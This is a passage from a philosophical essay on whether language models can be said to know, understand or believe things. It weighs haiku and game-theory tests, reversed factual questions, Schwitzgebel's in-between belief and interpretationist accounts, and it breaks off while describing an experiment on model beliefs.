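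These results are evidence that an exam designed for people can be an invalid test for a model. They show that GPT-4o doesn't understand haikus only if understanding a concept requires judging every relevant string correctly. People don't meet that standard. English speakers disagree about whether "fire" has one syllable or two, and a poet who knows the rule can miscount a line. Some concepts may not even have a single correct interpretation. A slant rhyme, for example, pairs words with similar but not identical sounds, and nobody has fixed how similar the sounds must be.

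Mancoridis and colleagues could reply that a person's interpretation is the rule she has in mind, so a poet who miscounts syllables still has the correct one. That is sensible, but then we should also discount models' slips before deciding what rule they follow. Alternatively, an interpretation could be the whole pattern of answers someone gives. But some people define the haiku correctly and still misjudge a few poems, so on this reading the definition isn't a keystone even for people. The argument works only if we judge people by their rules and models by their answers. Still, when a model misclassifies 28% of examples, it is doubtful that it has the correct rule.

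They concede that stating a definition may be too weak a test of understanding. We might not believe that a student understands the quadratic formula until we had seen him use it a few times. So they repeated the analysis with stricter keystones, and counted a model as understanding a concept if it then answered ten further questions correctly. Models passed 19% of the time when the keystone was only the definition, and 40% when they also had to classify four examples correctly first. The increase is modest, but the standard is strict, since someone who gets 95% of such questions right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

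Most philosophers don't require understanding to be perfect. In *Machine understanding*, a review of the philosophy and psychology of the subject, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) describe it as a matter of degree. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls. One looks up past observations and gets 83% of a test right. The other calculates the distance from Newton's laws but ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. Many people would say that the second program understands falling objects better, although it makes more mistakes. Chen and colleagues point out that someone who equates understanding with test performance, rather than treating performance as evidence of it, would disagree. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about astronomers. Kepler had some understanding of the planets' orbits, and Newton, who showed that elliptical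 orbits follow from an inverse-square law of force, had more.

A defender of the strict standard might answer that the haiku is much simpler than planetary motion, and that anyone who has grasped "5-7-5" has grasped the whole concept. This is plausible for the definition, but applying it also requires counting syllables, which is a separate skill.

### Errors that no person would make

The best reply for Mancoridis and colleagues depends on the kind of errors, not the number. GPT-4o explained correctly that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. Asked to supply the last word of a third line, it chose "soft", though the first line ended in "out". It then correctly answered that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme. A person who could explain the scheme and hear that the words don't rhyme would not have offered "soft". GPT-4o also stated that any two sides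 of a triangle must together be longer than the third, but when given a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it failed to name a possible length for the remaining side, though any number between 5 and 9 would have been correct.

It is hard to think of a person who would make these mistakes after giving those explanations. But Mancoridis and colleagues picked their examples to show mistakes that people typically wouldn't make, and they didn't give the tasks to any people. The LessWrong post makes this criticism, and adds that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. It offers no data either, and its author guesses that people would fail less often than the models did. (The post also understates the models' failures. It halves all the rates to undo the doubling, but Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only those for classifying, so the models failed 40% of the generating and editing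 tasks, not 20%.)

If a proper comparison showed that many of these errors are peculiar to models, it would strengthen the case against testing them with human exams, but it would leave open whether the models lacked the concept or had it and used it unreliably. GPT-4o may have written "soft" because it suited a lonely cat in the snow, without first checking the rhyme. If so, letting a model reason before answering should help. The results for the two DeepSeek models are mixed. R1, which reasons before answering, misclassified fewer examples than V3 (24% against 29%) but failed more of the editing tasks (52% against 36%), so reasoning in writing evidently wasn't all that the models needed.

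### Producing and judging

Two years earlier, West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, had reported a different split. They proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking work without the understanding that a person would need in order to produce it. If g measures how well someone generates answers to a task t, and u measures how well they understand such answers, the hypothesis is

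g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

where ε is some reasonably large margin. In other words, a person who writes as well as the model should understand clearly better than the model does.

"The Generative AI Paradox" tested understanding by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pick the right answer from a list, using 13 sets of language tasks such as continuing a dialogue or summarising an article. On 10 of the 13, at least one of the models wrote better answers than people but was worse at choosing the right one, and on 7 both models were. GPT-4 chose the right summary of a news article every time when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. In a second experiment, the models often failed to answer questions about text they had written. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house,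 then answered that they had sketched only one design.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because nobody measured whether the same person was good at both writing answers and choosing them. One group wrote the reference answers, and a separate group of crowd workers did the choosing. In the second experiment, West and colleagues assumed without testing it that people could answer questions about their own writing, which is likely for short texts.

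*The Future of Facts* (2026) describes models as usually better at judging answers than at producing them. Developers often have a model write many answers and then use a model to pick the best, which helps only if picking is easier than writing. In the paper's experiments with invented facts, models could verify facts better than they could generate them, but only over a certain range of exposure to the facts in training. The paper suggests that a different mechanism may be involved in West and colleagues' tasks, where models produced better than they judged. The models that Gekhman and colleagues tested also recognised answers that they rarely or never produced. If "understanding" means being able to judge, models understand less than they can produce on some tasks and more on others.

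Newer models have since replaced all those that West and colleagues and Mancoridis and colleagues tested. A brief search in October 2026 found no replication of either study with current models, although there may be one. In related work, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro work out the laws of invented worlds, rewrite them as working rules and make predictions. The models passed only 6 of 15 trials, but some of the failures had little to do with physics. GPT-5.5 passed all three stages in each of its five trials, but three of those trials still counted as failures, only because its set of laws was badly organised. Claude twice stated a law correctly and then dropped or distorted it in the rewriting, which resembles a potemkin, yet its predictions in those trials were right. In at least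 three trials, Gemini stated the laws wrongly at first but still made the right predictions. This is the reverse of GPT-4o's trouble with haikus, and is closer to the case of a native speaker who uses the subjunctive correctly but can't explain it.

Models can also fail to notice faults in definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) altered the definitions of technical terms and asked models whether they were correct. Every model missed the fault in 69 of the altered definitions, 62 of which left out part of the original. For example, a definition of "conversational" no longer said that the interaction is between a user and a system. The paper acknowledges that people would also find such gaps hard to spot, but its results are still a reason not to treat a fluent definition as proof that a model understands every part of it.

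### Ranking two models

We ordinarily say that a student who can define the sunk cost fallacy but never recognises it when he sees it has learned the definition but doesn't understand the idea. If a model defined concepts perfectly and did no better than chance at everything else, most people would say the same about the model, and there would be little to argue about. The models in this study did much better than chance at classifying, so it is natural to say that they partly understood the concepts. "Understand" allows for degrees more readily than "know" does. We can say that someone understands game theory fairly well, but it would be odd to say that she knows fairly well that Winstanley designed the lighthouse.

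Talk of degrees works best when a system's abilities are all at about the same level. Mancoridis and colleagues' results for game theory include two models that differ in opposite directions:

| Model | Classifying, wrong | Generating, wrong | Editing, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9% | 63% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 22% | 31% |

R1 was better at recognising examples, and Claude was better at constructing and changing them. Claude's true lead could be much smaller, since the figures for those tasks rest on at most nine answers per model. But if the figures are roughly right, it isn't obvious which model understood game theory better. A teacher with two such students would probably describe what each could do, and would hesitate to rank them unless the exam board required a single mark.

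## The argument that there is no determinate answer

A teacher who hesitates to rank two students may only need to see more of their work. But she may have seen all of it and found that "understands game theory better" doesn't single out either student. For language models, the argument that we are sometimes in her second position goes like this:

1. Whether a system knows a fact, reads a text or understands a concept depends on a cluster of abilities.
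2. In using these words, people have never settled which of the abilities decide the matter when they come apart, because in people they seldom do.
3. In some language models they come apart.
4. Nothing else settles the matter.
5. So some ascriptions of knowledge, reading or understanding to those models are neither true nor false.

This numbered version is a reconstruction. Its parts come from different writers, some of whom would reject the conclusion.

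### Where the premises come from

The first premise generalises the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002). On his account, to believe that there is beer in the fridge is to match a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of tendencies that people associate with that belief. The believer tends to say that there is beer when asked, go to the fridge when she wants one, feel surprised if she finds none, and conclude that there is beer in the house. No single tendency is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Schwitzgebel offers his account as an explication, a more exact replacement for an everyday idea that he finds a bit confused, so it isn't direct evidence of what "believe" ordinarily means, let alone "know" or "read". Wittgenstein's remarks on the family of cases that we call reading are closer to ordinary usage.

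The second premise comes mainly from Waismann's idea that past use can leave unforeseen cases undecided. Schwitzgebel helps explain why nobody needed to decide them. He thinks talk of beliefs is useful because people with some of the tendencies in a stereotype usually have many of the others, and that the stereotypes would have little purpose if mixed cases were the norm. The third premise rests on experiments such as those with reversed questions and haikus.

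The fourth premise has no obvious author, though Schwitzgebel comes closest when he writes that once we have described all of a person's relevant tendencies, there are no further facts to report about what she really believes. Someone who denies the premise can appeal to a definition, to a theory of how models work, or to interpretationism, the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour as a whole.

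The second premise is too strong as stated, because usage does settle some mixed cases. Most speakers would agree that Mrs T no longer knew that McKinley had been assassinated, and that a man with a name on the tip of his tongue does know it. So the third premise has to be that some models are mixed cases that usage doesn't settle. Model A looks like one, since it scores 98% on the direct question about the lighthouse and 30% on the reversed one. A critic can reply that A plainly does, or plainly doesn't, know who designed the lighthouse.

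### The robustness strategy

One way to argue that A doesn't know is to count its failures against it. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the robustness strategy. Since it expects a model with a capability to succeed at every type of task for which the capability is enough, we have to know which tasks those are. If knowing that Winstanley designed the lighthouse is enough for answering the reversed question, A's failure counts heavily against it. If the reversed question takes something more, the failure counts for little. Bayes' rule makes the difficulty plain:

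odds that A knows, after a failure = odds before × P(failure | A knows) / P(failure | A doesn't know)

Suppose that a system that doesn't know the fact fails the reversed question 95% of the time. If knowing the fact includes being able to answer in both directions, a system that knows it will almost never fail, so one failure nearly settles that the system doesn't know it. If knowing the fact requires only the direct answer, a system that knows it might still fail 70% of the time, so one failure lowers the odds that the system knows it by only about a quarter. An engineer can't find out which figure to use by running more tests on A, because the figure depends on what counts as knowing, which usage never settled, according to the second premise.

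Grzankowski and colleagues raise a similar worry, which they call the specificity problem. The problem is to decide which features of human belief are essential and which merely accompany it. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against something they believe. On a very fine-grained account, this discomfort is part of belief, so a system that never feels it may have no beliefs. On a very coarse account, even a chess computer has beliefs. They say that the decision depends on one's theory of belief, and they don't claim that there is no right answer.

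Grzankowski and colleagues also point to failures that we forgive in people. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though they know that it was Noah's ark. We don't conclude that they didn't know. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with how language models handle an old riddle, in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon then says of the injured son, "that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. The comparison supports the view that a system can have a piece of knowledge and fail to use it. But it is imperfect, as Grzankowski and colleagues partly concede, because people are probably less likely than models to fall for the altered riddle.

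A sceptic may also suspect that a model did well on a test because the questions were in its training data. This is hard to check, since developers seldom publish that data. Writing new questions helps, but it isn't clear how different they must be from existing ones. Changing the names in a familiar puzzle may not be enough. The suspicion matters much more when we ask whether a model understands a concept than when we ask whether it knows a fact such as who designed the lighthouse, since A must have got that answer from a text, as nearly everyone who knows it did.

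Grzankowski and colleagues are closer to the view that A knows. They think we should credit a system with mental states when it behaves as though it has them, unless we find a good reason not to. They compare such a system to a lifelong pen-pal, whom we would take to have a mind even if we had never met. However, this is only a starting point for A, since its 30% on the reversed question may or may not be a good reason to withdraw the credit.

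### Burundi and Rwanda

A different argument that A doesn't know starts from what a language model computes. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan discusses BOT, a simple question-answering system built around a language model. A user might casually say that BOT knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan accepts this as a convenient way of talking but denies that BOT "really" knows it. The model at its core only predicts sequences of words, and he argues that knowing that "Burundi" is the likely last word of a sentence about Rwanda's southern neighbour is different from knowing where Burundi is.

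Shanahan is right that knowing the likely word is different from knowing the fact. A child could learn to finish the sentence about Rwanda without knowing what a country is, but she couldn't say which country lies north of Burundi, or where a driver heading south out of Rwanda would end up. If a model can handle all such questions, it has learned more than how one sentence usually ends. The difference should therefore show up in which questions a system can answer, and if a system passes every test, Shanahan's contrast gives us little reason to deny that it knows. Model A passes some of the tests and fails others, so whether it knows is still unsettled.

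Shanahan could answer that even a perfect profile would come from predicting words. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that chatbots have minds, complain that sceptics often move from "it is an X" to "it is just an X". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton and is still worth a hundred dollars. To show that prediction excludes knowledge, the sceptic has to show that explaining what a model does by prediction means giving up explaining it by knowledge. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that it does. We can explain what a person does by her beliefs or by her neurons, and few people think the second explanation refutes the first. They add that predicting the next word can itself be a reasoning task, for example when the text is "All men are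 mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is".

Another question is whether language models represent anything beyond words. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, survey the main philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models do well by their standards. An earlier version, *does chatgpt have a mind?* (2024), calls the evidence that models represent the world quite strong, but treats as open whether they have the kind of beliefs and desires involved in making complex plans. Leaving that open is sensible, because a thing can represent a fact without knowing it, as a map does when it shows Burundi south of Rwanda.

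In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) writes that readers had wrongly taken him for a reductionist. He says that he didn't intend words like "really" and "just" as metaphysical pronouncements, and that he prefers to ask how people use words or how they should use them. He also stresses the difference between the bare model and a product like ChatGPT, which developers build around it. His denial that models know things is most convincing for the bare model, but people who say that "the model knows" usually have the product in mind.

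Read this way, Shanahan's view does little to weaken the argument. If "BOT doesn't really know" is advice about how to use the word "know", neither following nor ignoring it would show that past usage had already settled the question.

### Plain observation

Cappelen and Dever argue for the opposite answer. They start from observations anyone can make when using ChatGPT, such as that it understands a question about the capital of France, and conclude from these that it is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent.

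Cappelen and Dever expect sceptics to point to a language model's mistakes. They use the term "performance-existence fallacy" for the belief that poor performance is evidence of a lack of linguistic or cognitive capacities. A small child may refuse to answer a question because her imaginary friend told her to, or give a completely irrelevant reply, and nobody doubts that she has thoughts and plans. Adults make mistakes too, such as remembering events that never happened. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect recall who notice that humans can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago and conclude that humans have no minds.

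These examples show that it is a mistake to infer from someone's errors that she has no mind at all, but her errors can still be evidence that she doesn't know a particular thing. Although a child who gives four different answers to seven times eight obviously has a mind, her answers are excellent evidence that she doesn't know what seven times eight is. Marking an exam relies on this kind of inference. A's 30% is therefore no evidence that A has no mind, but it may still be a reason to deny that A knows this fact.

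One of Cappelen and Dever's chapters deals with hallucinations (confident statements of things that aren't so), failures of planning and fragile reasoning. They reply that all of this, and more, is true of humans. That reply could defend the claim that ChatGPT has *some* beliefs against a great deal of error, perhaps any amount that still left a recognisable conversation. The claim that A knows who designed the lighthouse is compatible with much less error. Suppose A's scores on all four questions fell a few points at a time, while its conversation on other subjects stayed as good as ever. By the time A named Winstanley no more often than it named any other engineer, it clearly wouldn't know. Somewhere before that point, careful observers who had all seen the same answers would begin to disagree or hesitate.

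Cappelen and Dever could say that this is ordinary vagueness, as with a pupil who half-remembers a fact. That seems right, but it concedes that some ascriptions are unsettled and leaves only the question of whether the ascription of knowledge to A is one of them. Observation doesn't answer that question, because what people observe depends on what they ask. Someone who asks A who designed the lighthouse will notice that it knows, and someone who asks it what Winstanley designed will notice just as plainly that it doesn't.

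They have another option, because they take seriously the idea that an alien mind could have thoughts unlike any of ours. Perhaps A definitely knows something that lets it name the man when given the lighthouse, but not the lighthouse when given the man, and no English sentence quite expresses what it knows. A's state would then be definite, but "A knows that Winstanley designed the lighthouse" would describe it imperfectly.

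### In-between belief

Schwitzgebel developed his account partly to deal with people who neither clearly have nor clearly lack a belief. One of his examples is Ellen, who studied Spanish at school and agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she has come across words like *anarquista*, which can be masculine, and she uses them correctly. Schwitzgebel says that it isn't quite right to say either that she believes all nouns ending in "a" are feminine or that she doesn't. He calls this an in-between case of believing.

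In-between belief is different from being unsure. Schwitzgebel's Geraldine sincerely tells a friend that her teenage son doesn't smoke marijuana, but she is afraid and suspicious when he slouches home late with bloodshot eyes. In some situations she is quite confident that he doesn't smoke it, and in others she is quite confident that he does, which is different from being 60% confident that he does. Schwitzgebel also claims that we could know everything there is to know about Ellen and Geraldine and still be unable to classify them as believing or not.

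Schwitzgebel doesn't count every lapse against a belief. If Joe keeps quiet about the beer in his fridge because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb, we excuse the silence and still say he believes the beer is there. We excuse a lapse less readily when it comes from distraction or poor reasoning. By these standards, A's failure on the reversed question is at best partly excused, because A isn't hiding anything and nothing outside it gets in the way. But Schwitzgebel also notes that mixed cases bother us less when they follow a familiar pattern, such as recognising a name without being able to recall it. If A can pick out the lighthouse from a list, it comes close to that pattern.

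All this supports the conclusion that A is an in-between case, but Schwitzgebel's view is milder than step 5 because it allows the speaker's purpose to settle what to say in many cases. He describes a child who has learned that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure whether they were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. If we are talking about how she will do in a quiz on dates, we might well say she believes that the Pilgrims landed in 1620, but in other conversations we wouldn't. Her state of mind is the same throughout, and the best description of it depends on what we need to know. In the same way, someone who only wants to ask A who designed various buildings can fairly say that A knows who designed the lighthouse, while someone who wants it to list each engineer's works can fairly say that it doesn't. There is no settled answer mainly when the speaker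 has no particular use in mind, or several that conflict, as when a company advertises how many facts its model knows.

Schwitzgebel applied his account to language models in a blog post, *How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs* (2023). He proposed a new concept, belief\* (with an asterisk), which leaves consciousness out. A model has a belief\* that p, roughly, if

- it consistently says p when asked directly
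- it often says p when p is relevant to something else
- it rarely denies p or claims not to know
- it commonly draws the obvious conclusions from p and its other beliefs\*.

GPT-4 did well on these conditions when the topic was the capital of France. It contradicted Schwitzgebel when he suggested that the capital was Nice, and it used the fact that Paris is the capital to advise a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. But when he asked which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron and then, without explanation, technetium. The correct answer is cobalt. He concluded that GPT-4 might believe\* that Paris is the capital of France, but that it didn't believe\* anything about which element is two to the right of manganese.

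Paris is close to a clear yes and cobalt is a clear no. Neither is an in-between case, so the contrast doesn't support indeterminacy, though people sometimes take it as evidence. It does show that one model can be near opposite ends of the scale for different claims, so "does GPT-4 believe\* *this*?" is a better question than "does GPT-4 have beliefs\*?" The periodic table is also an odd test of belief, because a model can work out the answer by counting. When Schwitzgebel put the question to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in March 2025, it answered iron, wrote out the sequence of elements, and ended by correctly naming cobalt. That looks more like correcting a sum than having a mixed belief. A is a better example, since it meets the first condition easily, the second about half the time, and the third only if its wrong answers to the reversed question don't amount to denials.

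Schwitzgebel also holds, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, that conscious experience, such as feeling surprised at an empty fridge, is an important part of what we care about when we say that someone believes something. A system with no experiences would therefore be an in-between believer at best, even if it scored 100% on every test. Those who see no such connection between belief and consciousness can reject this and still accept what he says about Ellen.

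### Moore and Botterill's objection

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, think Schwitzgebel mistakes the effects of a belief for the belief itself. They take a belief to be a stored mental representation that carries information and helps to cause what we say, do and feel. On this view, many of Schwitzgebel's mixed cases have simple explanations. In one, you could once instantly recall the name of an old friend, Konstantin, but twenty years later you need effort or a hint. Moore and Botterill say the name is still stored but is harder to access. In another, Ben reads that a bridge on his way to work has closed and complains to his wife about it, but the next morning he drives straight towards the bridge. He may have acquired the new belief but failed to access it while half asleep.

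The same treatment would make A's case fairly simple. A would know that Winstanley designed the lighthouse, because it has stored that fact. Its 30% score on the reversed question would measure only how often it retrieves the fact when asked that way.

This may be correct, but it depends on what A has stored. The models that Coda-Forno and colleagues trained seemed to store the two directions of a fact as separate entries. If A is like them and has only the entry that leads from the lighthouse to Winstanley, there is no stored entry that the reversed question fails to reach. Moore and Botterill would then have to say whether one entry is enough for believing that Winstanley designed the lighthouse, which is hardly easier than the question we began with. They don't promise an answer to every such question. They write that having a representation should not be confused with what someone really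 believes, and they accept some vagueness about the latter. So they and Schwitzgebel agree that there are mixed cases but disagree about what explains them.

Moore and Botterill's second objection is to the stereotypes. What people do because of a belief depends on what they want, as when Socrates drank from a cup he believed contained hemlock. The problem is worse for bookish beliefs, such as that Napoleon died on St Helena. This belief affects hardly anything people do in ordinary life, so the only tendency its holders all seem to share is to say so when they are asked and want to be informative. Moore and Botterill call that a "lamentably thin" stereotype.

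The belief about the lighthouse is bookish too, so the objection bears directly on the first premise. If the stereotype consisted only of saying "Winstanley" when asked, A would match it 98% of the time, and there would be no other tendencies for A to lack. But even a bookish belief involves more than one tendency. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena will normally object if you tell her that he died in Paris, and will mention him if you ask which famous people died on St Helena. Socrates' case is also less of a worry for chat assistants than for people, because developers train assistants to answer questions informatively, so we seldom have to wonder whether A knew the answer but withheld it.

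Schwitzgebel's article on robots replies to philosophers who identify beliefs with inner structures. Suppose your friend Jordan acts, feels and reasons exactly like someone who thinks that plaid dungarees are hideous, but has a very different inner architecture. We could say that Jordan only "schmelieves" it. But we would soon want a word for what Jordan shares with ordinary believers, and Schwitzgebel expects we would end up using that word for nearly everything. This argument is persuasive about Jordan, who has all the usual tendencies, but less helpful for A, which has only some of them.

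In the same article he suspects that the everyday concept of belief contains conflicting strands. People sometimes talk as though beliefs were items in storage and sometimes as though they were patterns in what someone does. If so, ordinary usage may not support either Schwitzgebel's theory or Moore and Botterill's, and a verdict on A that depended on either theory would not be one English speakers had already reached.

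### How far current models come apart

The third premise requires only that some models have some of the relevant abilities and lack others. GPT-4 may be enough, since it could name Tom Cruise's mother but, when given her name, could not name her son. Later progress can't change what was true of GPT-4. But research on language models dates quickly, and the argument would be of mostly historical interest if newer models had stopped behaving like this.

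For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) collected 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They compared the models in each paper with the best one available when the researchers ran their tests. Their main measure was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, compared with 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

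The 10.45-point figure calls for some caution because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor examined gave the date of testing, so they had to estimate it for most papers. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also choose models more carefully, so the true figure for the whole literature could lie anywhere between 3.52 and 10.45. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't repeat any of the evaluations, and they point out that an old finding may still hold for new models. Their audit covers applied research, so although it gives us a reason to check the experiments on reversed questions and haikus, we can't use its figures to decide how much to discount them.

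Two of their other findings are more relevant to the third premise. They estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested, and "language models can't apply the concepts they define" would be one such conclusion. They also found that only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models report whether reasoning was switched on. That setting can matter a good deal, since written reasoning closed most of GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions in Calderon and colleagues' tests.

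In recent models, the reversal gap for well-documented facts has become small, but some of these models still often fail to combine facts they can state one at a time, unless they write out their reasoning. There seem to be no comparable results on current models for haikus or game theory.

A small gap between average scores can hide many mixed cases. With reasoning on, GPT-5 got about 95% of the direct questions right and about 93% of the reversed ones. If it also missed the reversed form of every fact it missed in the direct form, it got exactly one form right for about 2% of the facts. If it never missed both forms of the same fact, that figure is about 12% (5% + 7%). Researchers would have to report GPT-5's results fact by fact to show how many facts are like the lighthouse for it.

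## Whether one belief can explain many answers

Someone who denies the fourth premise, that nothing else settles the matter, may think it a mistake to consider A's abilities one at a time. We explain what people do by what they believe and want, and we judge the explanation by how well it fits everything they do. Interpretationists think that having a belief is just a matter of its being part of the best such explanation. On this view, if the belief that Winstanley designed the lighthouse makes the best sense of A's behaviour as a whole, then A has that belief, however it scores on one kind of question. This would matter for knowledge too, since on most accounts A can't know that Winstanley designed the lighthouse without believing it.

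### Interpretationism

Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett developed the view in the early 1970s. Davidson imagined an interpreter who must work out a stranger's language and beliefs together, from what the stranger says and when. If the stranger utters a certain sentence whenever it rains, the sentence may mean that it is raining, but only if he notices the weather and says what he thinks. The interpreter therefore has to assume that the stranger is mostly right and mostly consistent, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Lewis supposed that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl and asked how those facts fix what Karl believes, wants and means. Dennett proposed that we can predict what something will do by treating it as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expecting it to act accordingly. He called this taking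 the intentional stance.

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, set three conditions for beliefs and desires to explain behaviour well. The explanation must predict accurately (accuracy), do so in a wide range of circumstances that we can specify independently (power), and yield its predictions easily (tractability). "The apple wanted to reach the ground" is tractable but has no power, because we can't tell when an apple wants to fall except by watching it fall. "She wanted coffee" lets us predict that a woman will stop buying it after several cups and may want it again tomorrow. Atomic physics might in principle predict her behaviour more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

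They argue that interpretationists can make a case for beliefs in language models. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like, the model may answer that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation from the training data and the weights would be correct but unmanageable. Supposing that the model believes Lu is a French history professor, and has some general beliefs about such people, is much easier. Attributing beliefs can work even when the model makes something up. If it claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge.

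In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein are more hesitant. They grant that it seems natural to explain the behavior of coding agents, which plan, write and test software over many steps, by attributing to them beliefs about the code and a desire to meet the user's specification. But the user supplies the goal, each session starts afresh, and training may leave a patchwork of competing tendencies instead of the coherent set of desires an interpretationist hopes to find. They think instability is potentially the most serious threat, because a slight change of wording can make a model behave very differently. They also mention, but don't pursue, the possibility that there is no determinate fact about how our concepts apply to these systems.

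A common complaint about interpretationism is that it attributes beliefs to too many things. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which behaves as if it wanted to clean the flat. An interpretationist can answer that "it turns when it hits something" predicts a simple vacuum cleaner's behaviour just as easily and more accurately. This answer is less convincing for a chess computer, whose moves nobody could predict by following its calculations. Lederman and Mahowald would probably accept that a chess computer has beliefs, since they stress that spiders and fish may have them too. DeVita prefers a neutral vocabulary, in which a system has a "K-state" when it draws on stored information to produce the right output for a query. David Chalmers's "quasi-belief" also tries to keep the useful part of belief and leave the rest open.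 For A, the neutral vocabulary is accurate but not much help, because it would only tell us that A nearly always enters the K-state for the direct question and usually doesn't for the reversed one, which we can already see from the table of its scores.

### What interpretationism implies about A

We can try the three criteria on A by counting how often each of three interpretations would predict its answers wrongly.

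| Interpretation | Direct | Paraphrase | Reversed | Two-step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A believes that Winstanley designed the lighthouse, so it will answer correctly | 2% | 10% | 70% | 45% | 32% |
| A has no such belief, so it will answer wrongly | 98% | 90% | 30% | 55% | 68% |
| A can get from the lighthouse to Winstanley but not back | 2% | 10% | 30% | 45% | 22% |

The first interpretation is much more accurate than the second, so an interpretationist has a reason to credit A with the belief, and the fourth premise is weaker than it looked. But the result depends on which questions people ask. If more than about 71% were reversed and the rest were direct, it would be more accurate to say that A lacks the belief. The third interpretation is the most accurate, though it is clumsier and ascribes no belief that we have an ordinary phrase for.

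Interpretationists would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler description. Lederman and Mahowald require only that an explanation do "sufficiently well" on the three criteria together, and whether it does may depend on the alternative explanations. They add that if a model's answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, at some point it would not have beliefs about Lu, and that a model this inconsistent about everything would have no beliefs. They don't say how much inconsistency is too much, and it is hard to see how they could without stipulating a threshold.

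### Rival interpretations

Davidson accepted that several interpretations might fit everything a person says and does. He thought this no more worrying than the choice between temperature scales. We convert Celsius into Fahrenheit by

F = 1.8 × C + 32

and nobody asks whether a room is *really* at 20 or *really* at 68. Both scales agree about which of two days is warmer, so that is a fact about the weather. They disagree about whether one day is twice as hot as another, since 20 is twice 10 but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. "Twice as hot" therefore depends on the scale.

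By this standard, a difference between two interpretations is harmless if we can convert each into the other and both lead us to expect the same behaviour. Suppose a model will bet that a patient has kidney disease whenever the possible gain is more than half the possible loss. Let p be how likely it thinks the disease is, and w how much it values a point if the patient is ill compared with a point if he is well. It accepts the bet when

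p × w × gain > (1 − p) × loss

The condition becomes 2 × gain > loss if p is 2/3 and w is 1, and also if p is 1/2 and w is 2. So we can't use bets of this kind to determine whether the model thinks the disease is likely and values all points equally, or is evenly divided about the disease and cares more about winning when the patient is ill.

The two interpretations are equivalent as descriptions of the model's betting, but the choice between them matters when someone adopts the belief without the desire that goes with it. A doctor who wants the model's opinion of the patient, for example, needs to know whether it is 67% or 50%. She could ask the model for a figure, and an answer of 50% would favour the second interpretation. A defender of the first could insist that the model wants to hide its opinion, but he would have to explain why, and she could check the further predictions that followed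 from his explanation.

Dennett went further than Davidson. In "Real Patterns" (1991) he argued that two interpretations could even predict different behaviour, each going wrong in different places, with no further fact to show which described the person's real beliefs. Lewis, by contrast, held that if two very different interpretations ever met all the requirements perfectly, we must have overlooked a requirement. But he was readier to allow ties when no interpretation fits perfectly and several fall short in different ways. A's case is more like this, since no simple set of beliefs leads a rational agent to name the designer 98% of the time and the lighthouse 30% of the time.

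### Sixteen questions about one patient

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) based an experiment on interpretationism. They start from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's formulation, in which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. They reason that if a model has a belief about whether a patient has kidney disease, one number for the strength of that belief should predict the model's answers to many different questions about the patient.

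They used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model saw details such as a patient's age, weight and medical history, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it saw part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to work out which of them are werewolves, and the unknown was whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, the model had to judge which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result.

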